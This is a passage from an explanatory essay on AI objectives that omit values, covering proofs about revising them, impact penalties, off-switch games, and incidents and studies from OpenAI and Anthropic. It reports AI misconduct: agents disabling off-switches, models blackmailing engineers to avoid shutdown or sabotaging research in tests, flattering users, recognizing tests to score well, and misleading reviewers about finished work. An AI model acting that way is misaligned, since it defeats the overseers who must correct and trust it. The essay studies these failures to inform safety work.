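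Learned reward models therefore still leave out values, mostly because the data leaves them out. They probably omit less than hand-written objectives do, because general knowledge from language models fills many of the gaps that comparisons leave. That knowledge helps most with familiar values that are visible in the output, such as the length of a shift. It protects least when the harm happens out of sight, or when a strong optimizer finds outputs unlike anything in the training data.

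An omission of this kind is harder to spot than one in a written instruction, because nobody can read a reward model and see what is missing. But the company can test for it by cutting an hour of rest from each of a few hundred schedules, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the scores fall as much as managers think they should. If they fall too little, the company would find the gap before any program had optimized against the reward model. The company would have to think of testing rest, though, and it couldn't test sleep the same way unless the schedules recorded it.

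## Which remedies work inside the model?

The theorems about harm assume that people set one objective and never change it, and that nothing protects what it omits. In the last part of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop these two assumptions one at a time, then both together. They keep the compactness condition, so a fixed incomplete objective would still be dangerous wherever the floors are low enough. They also assume that U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that each further unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the one before and takes no fewer resources.

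One example is enough to compare the remedies. Suppose the parcel company has 10 units of resources to divide among speed, rest and quiet, and each unit produces one unit of any of the three. All the floors are zero. True utility is the sum of 1 − e^(−s) over the three attributes, where s is an attribute's level, so each adds at most 1. The fleet starts with 8 of speed and 1 each of rest and quiet, written (8, 1, 1), which gives a true utility of about 2.26. The best state has about 3.33 of each and a true utility of about 2.89.

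The objective can include only two attributes. If the company chooses speed and rest and then does not intervene, the program reduces quiet to zero. It ends at (5, 5, 0), with a true utility of about 1.99, so people are worse off than at the start.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

If the program must leave quiet unchanged, it can only move resources between speed and rest. It therefore stops at (4.5, 4.5, 1), where true utility is about 2.61.

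Proposition 2 gives the general rule. The proxy is true utility with every omitted attribute set to its starting value. As long as the omitted attributes stay at those values, the proxy equals true utility, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

The proposition requires the machine to leave the unnamed attributes unchanged and the proxy to weigh the named ones correctly. If the company used the proxy 2 × speed + rest instead, the program would move the last unit of rest to speed. True utility would fall to about 1.63, even though quiet hadn't changed.

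How much people can gain also depends on which attributes the company names. If it names rest and quiet and holds speed at 8, nothing improves, because the two units shared by rest and quiet are already split in the best way.

The rule could be slightly looser, since the machine only has to keep omitted attributes from falling. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

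### Impact measures

Some researchers have tried to avoid needing a list by penalizing change in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the reward at every step, equal to β times a measure of how far the world has moved from a baseline. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but it still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

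Two obvious choices of baseline give the robot bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and a robot with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is instead the world in which the robot never acted, the robot may undo what it was rewarded for. In another test, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also simulate what would happen afterwards, to catch delayed effects.

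*Relative reachability* measures change by how much less able the robot has become to reach other states, averaged over all states. An earlier measure depended only on whether the robot could get back to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases carried the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability distinguishes the two, though perhaps less than people would want. Suppose there are ten vases, all whole at the start, and each can be whole or broken, giving 1,024 possible arrangements. Breaking one vase puts half the arrangements permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all ten gives a penalty of 0.999, so the first vase broken adds slightly more to the penalty than the other nine together.

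Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. They call this *attainable utility preservation*. The agent's reward is

R − λ × (total change in ability) / (total ability),

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The other goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had described to the agent. Turner and colleagues explain that one harmful action gets in the way of many goals at once, as a broken vase does for every goal that involves vases. Too much caution makes the agent useless, however. Reaching the target in these worlds earned 1 but ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to do anything else. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an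 agent with λ above 1 never finished.

Both measures protect options, which are only loosely related to what people value. If the fleet program cuts drivers' sleep tonight, it can restore the old schedule tomorrow, so almost every state remains reachable. The penalty for cutting sleep could therefore be close to zero, even though sleep is what the company is neglecting. Krakovna and colleagues claim only that their approach supplies some necessary ingredients of a solution.

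Research on side effects in language-model agents has so far mostly focused on detecting them during evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). An exception is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which tests remedies on agents whose favors to each other may harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% among favors designed as traps. But the agents also granted fewer favors (70.5% instead of 77.5%), and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. An automatic check that reported broken code seems instead to have helped the agents keep granting favors in safer ways. In both cases the researchers already knew what harm to look for, so these remedies are closer to adding an omitted attribute to the objective than to protecting unknown ones.

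### Revising the objective

The second remedy lets people step in at regular intervals. Each time, they see everything that has happened so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off. If they switch it off, the world stops changing.

This isn't enough to guarantee any benefit. In Proposition 3, a machine can raise a named attribute by a hundredth of a unit while lowering an omitted one by a hundred units. This raises its score, which is all the objective requires. However short the interval, some machine of this kind does net harm before the first review. The only way to rule out a loss is to switch the machine off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising".

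They therefore also assume that the machine is *efficient*. It may not move to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, is at least as close to the current state in every attribute, and is closer in one. For example, if the objective names rest and quiet, the program can't go from (8, 1, 1) to (6, 2, 1), because (7, 2, 1) has the same rest and quiet and cuts speed less. The machine can still take resources from omitted attributes, but everything it takes goes to the named ones.

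Under Theorem 3, people should name the attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those where a unit of resources currently does the most good. The proxy is again true utility with the omitted attributes set to their current values. Then, in some neighborhood of the current state, every state with a higher proxy score that an efficient machine can reach also has a higher true utility.

In the example, speed has a sensitivity of about 0.0003, and rest and quiet each have a sensitivity of about 0.37. The company should therefore name rest and quiet and leave out speed, even though it might have thought speed was the whole point of the program. The first small transfers from speed gain about a thousand times as much utility as they lose.

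The proof follows the same reasoning. Every unit of resources taken from an omitted attribute goes to one with a higher sensitivity, so the transfer gains more than it loses. Sensitivities change as the machine moves, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows in proportion to the distance, so the gain is larger for short enough moves.

The word "neighborhood" matters because the program doesn't stop at the best possible state. If it takes one unit a day from speed and divides it equally between rest and quiet, it reaches that state after about four days and 16 hours. It then keeps taking from speed, since nothing in its objective requires it to preserve speed.

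| Days since the start | Speed | Rest | Quiet | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.26 |
| 4⅔ | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.89 |
| 7 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.99 |

A company that checked after a week would find a smaller improvement than it could have had, and one that checked after eight days would find its customers without parcels. Proposition 4 deals with this by limiting the machine's speed. Between reviews, the machine can travel at most its top speed times the interval, and improvement is guaranteed if everything within that distance lies inside the neighborhood. People can meet this requirement by checking more often or slowing the machine down.

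In the model, a late review is seldom a permanent disaster, because resources can flow back. At (0, 5, 5), the company could name speed in the objective and the program would start to restore it. The reviewer who summarized the paper in the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that the frequency of revisions matters even when changes are reversible. Frequency matters more when changes are irreversible. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a faulty reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment.

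Revision can also get stuck before it reaches the best state. Suppose the objective can name only one attribute and the fleet starts at (6, 3, 1). Quiet has the highest sensitivity, so the company names it. An efficient program may take the resources from rest instead of speed, which leads to (6, 2, 2) and a true utility of about 2.73. Rest and quiet now have equal sensitivity. If the company names either one, the program might take from the other and lower true utility, so the theorem guarantees no safe next step.

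### Combining the two

Proposition 5 uses both remedies at once. In each round, people name the attribute with the highest sensitivity and the one with the lowest, and the machine leaves all the others unchanged. The machine therefore moves resources from the attribute where they do the least good to the one where they do the most.

At (8, 1, 1), speed has the lowest sensitivity, and rest and quiet tie for the highest, so the company has to choose between them and picks rest. The program divides the nine units of speed and rest equally, since that is the best split for those two attributes. Quiet is then the most sensitive attribute, so the company names it in the second round, together with speed.

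| Round | Named attributes | Speed | Rest | Quiet | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.26 |
| 1 | Speed and rest | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.61 |
| 2 | Speed and quiet | 2.75 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 2.86 |
| 3 | Speed and rest | 3.63 | 3.63 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| 4 | Speed and quiet | 3.19 | 3.63 | 3.19 | 2.89 |

True utility rises in every round and approaches the best possible value. The first two rounds provide about 95% of the available gain.

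The proof has two steps. True utility can't fall in any round, by Proposition 2, so it must approach some limit. At that limit no resources can be idle and all the sensitivities must be equal, because otherwise another round would bring a further gain. When sensitivities are equal, a small transfer between attributes gains as much as it loses, and with a concave U and a convex C, larger transfers can't do better. (The published proof swaps U and C in two places, but the supplement to *Avoiding the Midas Touch* has them the right way around.)

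The proof doesn't account for attributes that are already at their floor. Suppose the third attribute is the shine on the vans, which people value a thousandth as much as the others, and the fleet is at 6 of speed, 4 of rest and 0 of shine. Shine has the lowest sensitivity and rest the highest, so the rule pairs them. Shine can't go any lower and speed has to stay fixed, so the program does nothing, although moving a unit from speed to rest would help. People can fix this by choosing the least sensitive attribute from those still above their floors.

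### What the proofs assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the combination needs the assumptions behind both remedies, but it seems to need slightly less. If the omitted attributes can't change and the proxy score keeps rising, true utility rises too, even if the machine is inefficient and people respond slowly. People only have to let each round make real progress before they start the next.

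| Assumption | Omitted attributes fixed | Objective revised | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proxy weighs the named attributes correctly | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The machine can keep every omitted attribute from changing | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The machine wastes no resources | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| People can see all the attributes and compare their sensitivities | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
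| People react before the machine has gone too far | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| People can always change the objective | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

Some of these remedies are demanding because the company would have to observe drivers' sleep and residents' quiet as easily as delivery times, and know how much another unit of each is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also warn that the machine mustn't hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy. In their model it can't, because this ability isn't one of the attributes and takes no resources. In a real fleet, dispatchers spend hours reviewing the schedules, and the program could use those hours for deliveries. If the objective omits oversight, the program can increase deliveries by cutting it, just as it can by cutting drivers' rest.

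Turner and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from the people who want to shut it down keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so it should be penalized. But the version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off-switch in a test where it would otherwise have been shut down after two steps. The penalty compared each action with waiting one step, which still left the agent time to disable the switch. For a goal that simply rewards staying on, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being off would give 250.

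A reader of the Alignment Newsletter commented that the model sounded great for studying what happens after researchers can build impact measures and systems that accept correction. That is fair, because the propositions show that these two abilities would be enough under the other assumptions, but don't show how to achieve either one.

### Is the remedy circular?

Neth objects that choosing each new proxy by sensitivity requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. They would also have to measure changes in true utility, because sensitivity is such a change. If they can do all this, Neth sees no clear reason to use a proxy at all. Someone who knows which omitted attributes currently matter most seems to have solved most of the specification problem.

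One reply is that knowing what matters most now is much easier than knowing what would matter in every possible state. At (8, 1, 1) the company only has to know that another unit of rest is worth more than another unit of speed. The true ratio is about 1,100 to 1, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 gives the right choice. The comparison gets harder as the fleet improves, but a wrong choice also does less harm. After the fourth round, the highest sensitivity is only about 1.5 times the lowest, and the fleet is within 0.003 of the best possible true utility.

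When the omitted attributes stay fixed, the company doesn't need to rank the sensitivities. A badly chosen pair wastes a round but does no harm, provided the proxy weighs those two attributes correctly. Under the model's assumptions, the company could go through all the pairs in turn and still approach the best state. Three attributes make only three pairs, but a hundred make 4,950, so some idea of which attributes matter most would save a lot of time.

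Complete specification looks much harder. Marklund and colleagues derive their large information requirement for an objective that people fix in advance. They say that modifying the objective typically resolves the problems seen so far. Revising an objective also takes information, but people can supply it for the states that come up.

Experiments give this reply some support. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a system on a hand-written reward. They collect judgments comparing its behavior with that of a safe reference system, and use them to learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. They repeat this until the behavior improves. In one of their examples of a faulty reward, rewarding average traffic speed can lead self-driving cars to block highway on-ramps. On a set of test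 problems, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, since correcting a few mistakes can be enough.

But the comparisons in these experiments came from a formula based on the true reward, so the simulated judges took every relevant attribute into account. Real people might not notice the cars waiting on the on-ramp. The results support the claim that local corrections can take little effort, but they don't address Neth's point about attributes that people can't measure.

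Neth's objection is strongest for those attributes. Suppose nobody at the company has thought about quiet. The company will never put it in a pair, and no ranking of the attributes it knows about will reveal the omission. If the program can take resources from quiet, it will end at (5, 5, 0), with a true utility of 1.99. If some general limit on its impact happens to hold quiet at 1, it will end at (4.5, 4.5, 1), with a true utility of 2.61. The company can't raise that to 2.89 until a resident complains about the noise.

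## Does revising the objective work in practice?

The remedies in the previous section help only once someone has noticed what the objective leaves out. A company might not have to wait for a complaint if its program treated the objective as possibly incomplete from the start. Researchers have built small systems that do this, but companies that deploy AI mostly revise the objective themselves, often after something has gone wrong.

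### Treating the objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behavior in them. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants only in those situations.

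The method starts with a range of possible true rewards. For each one, it assumes that the chance that the designer would write the stated reward is proportional to e^(β·V). V measures how well the behavior produced by the stated reward would score on that true reward in the situations the designer had in mind, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

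Suppose the parcel company tested its program only at depots where every driver had eight hours of rest. If the true score is speed + b × rest, these tests provide no information about b. A program that follows its instruction literally assumes that b = 0, while inverse reward design might treat −2, 0 and 2 as equally likely. A new schedule that is three units faster but cuts rest by three hours would then change the true score by 9, 3 or −3. A program that judges the schedule by its worst case would reject it, but one that uses the average, 3, would accept it, as the literal program does. Uncertainty about b therefore protects rest only if the program is also cautious.

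Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for dirt, grass and targets but not for lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. Even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, the cautious robot avoided lava more often than one that followed the stated reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

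The main drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The cautious program likewise rejects a schedule that is three units faster and adds three hours of rest, because the true score could change by −3, 3 or 9. It would accept the schedule if it could rule out negative values of b, but that requires some knowledge of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. The range of possible rewards also has to include something close to the true one. If none of the possible rewards has a term for noise, the program can't be uncertain about how much quiet matters.

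### Learning while helping

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. The machine keeps learning about the reward as they work, so it has a reason to watch what the person does and to ask questions.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, built in Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas the games that earlier researchers had solved had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. A standard training method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its early guesses had lost points. The researchers' own method learns to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then uses these predictions to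 choose what to build.

Working with a simulated person, this assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When players broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant could infer the mistake and remove the others.

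This demonstrates fast correction well, but the problem of omission doesn't arise in the game. Every possible goal is an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant can always represent the true one. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it may misread their corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues leave application to language models for future work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes provably optimal learning in these games as an open problem and proposes methods for a subclass called communication games.

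### Would an uncertain agent let people stop it?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot aims to benefit the person but doesn't know whether the action would. If the person allows only beneficial actions, letting the person decide is never worse than acting at once, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

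For example, suppose a new schedule is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the program thinks it has an 80% chance of being good. Using it immediately is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a dispatcher who always judges correctly is worth 8, because the dispatcher blocks the schedule if it's bad. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the program becomes more certain, and a dispatcher who makes mistakes can eliminate it.

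| Program's estimate that the schedule is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect dispatcher | Dispatcher's error rate above which the program won't wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is sure of its estimate defers only to someone who never makes mistakes. This is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the agent's estimate can be wrong. If the program can't represent the value of quiet, it may be certain that a noisy schedule is good and conclude that a dispatcher who rejects it is mistaken.

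Neth (2025) makes a more general version of this objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The off-switch game was supposed to help because nobody can write down the right reward function. But people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves. Once their signals can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about what they want, and those are presumably just as hard to get right. In Neth's example, an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, it books the hotel without asking.

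Neth also questions whether real agents would meet the proof's other assumptions. The proof requires them to maximize expected utility and be certain of updating their beliefs correctly, which is computationally intractable in general. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid information. Neth grants that an agent might still defer most of the time, but a single failure could be catastrophic if the change is permanent.

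*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when an assistant and a person have different information, the assistant may have a reason not to defer, even if the person is perfectly rational. For instance, a dispatcher who hasn't heard about a road closure might reject a sensible detour. Even giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses another weakness, which is that an agent with other sources of the same information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

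Uncertainty is still useful, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds it necessary for deference when people are imperfectly rational. But these results describe idealized agents, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to these agents' decision rules. How well revision works for deployed systems therefore depends mostly on what developers do.

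### Five days with a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

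This is closer to a badly weighted objective than to a complete omission, since the main signal was still there. The omission was clearer in the tests before launch, none of which measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. The standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial partly relied on the same kind of thumbs ratings that the training rewarded, so it was unlikely to show that those ratings had become a poor guide.

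The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could correct the problem quickly, in five days, because flattery shows up in ordinary conversations and the company still had the old model. But restoring the old model didn't undo any decisions people made over the weekend on the flattering model's advice, and neither account includes an estimate of how often that happened.

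Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, try some models with volunteers before launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when those problems can't be measured perfectly and the user trials look good. The last commitment is probably the most important, because it means an expert's unease can be enough to stop a launch before anyone has a way to measure the problem.

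### A written objective that people can revise

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. An episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) describes it as a 20,000-word document that plays a direct role in training. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For now, it generally puts supporting human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The written objective therefore explicitly protects people's ability to correct the model, an ability that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume.

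Revising a written specification works only if training changes the model's behavior to match. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before fine-tuning them on examples of good behavior. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the specification. This is encouraging evidence that developers can change a model's values by changing the text, but a mistake in the text could also affect behavior far beyond the cases the developers had in mind.

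### Do patches carry over to new cases?

Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible failure in advance. If so, it matters a great deal whether fixing one failure prevents others.

Suppose a system can fail in 200 equally likely ways, two of which do permanent harm. If each patch prevents only the failure that prompted it, the chance of avoiding permanent harm is about 81% over the first 20 failures and about 25% over the first 100. If failures continue, permanent harm eventually becomes certain. Now suppose the failures fall into 20 families of ten, and each patch prevents a whole family. Then at most 20 failures can ever happen. If the two that do permanent harm belong to different families, the chance that neither ever happens is 81%.

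In *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 study at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues examined how well patches generalize. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. The researchers mainly blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of the model using tools to act on its own.

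They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the tests. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged across three tests that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
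| The same, with more discussion of its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the scores on these tests but didn't reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. The advice examples looked much less like the tests, yet they produced the best overall result on an older version of the audit. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal, since misbehavior was about 1% when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better and 19% without that step.

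In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

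A patch that improves only test results can be worse than no patch, because it hides the remaining problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can also score well because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is how *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into how models work internally, explains Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on misalignment tests.

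Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller models and that their tests cover a finite set of failures. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say the methods might become less effective as models become more capable, though they have seen no sign of this so far.

### When people can keep up

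Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for revision holds only if people respond before the machine has gone too far. They have to notice the harm, decide what to do and carry out the change in that time. If the fleet program shortens drivers' sleep by another minute each day, and the company takes 30 days to notice, 10 to decide and 5 to change the schedules, drivers will be sleeping 45 minutes less a night by the end. A program that worked ten times as fast would shorten their sleep by seven and a half hours in the same 45 days.

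Noticing what an objective leaves out may be the hardest part of revising it when AI systems report on their own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes write-ups that convinced reviewers a system had accomplished something when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. More frequent reviews don't help much if the reviewers rely on such reports.

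A quick response also can't repair every harm. OpenAI could restore the old model, but patients at the English hospital that delayed follow-up appointments lost their sight permanently. Where harm is irreversible, people need to catch it in a trial or prevent it with a constraint.

The people who can revise an objective also have to want to. Suppose faster schedules earn the parcel company an extra $5,000 a day but harm its drivers. Each week the company spends asking for more evidence earns it another $35,000, so it has a reason to keep asking. Making the company liable for the drivers' injuries could remove that incentive, as could giving the decision to someone who doesn't share the profit. A program can also gain from delay if the revision would lower its score under the current objective. The off-switch game is an attempt to remove this incentive.

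Marklund and colleagues expect continually updating the objective to work better than fixing it in advance, because people can react to what they observe, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from its surroundings. They leave open when this would avert a catastrophe. People can't prevent a disaster that comes without warning by reacting to what they observe, but the agent could help prevent one by asking beforehand if it is unsure about the value at stake.
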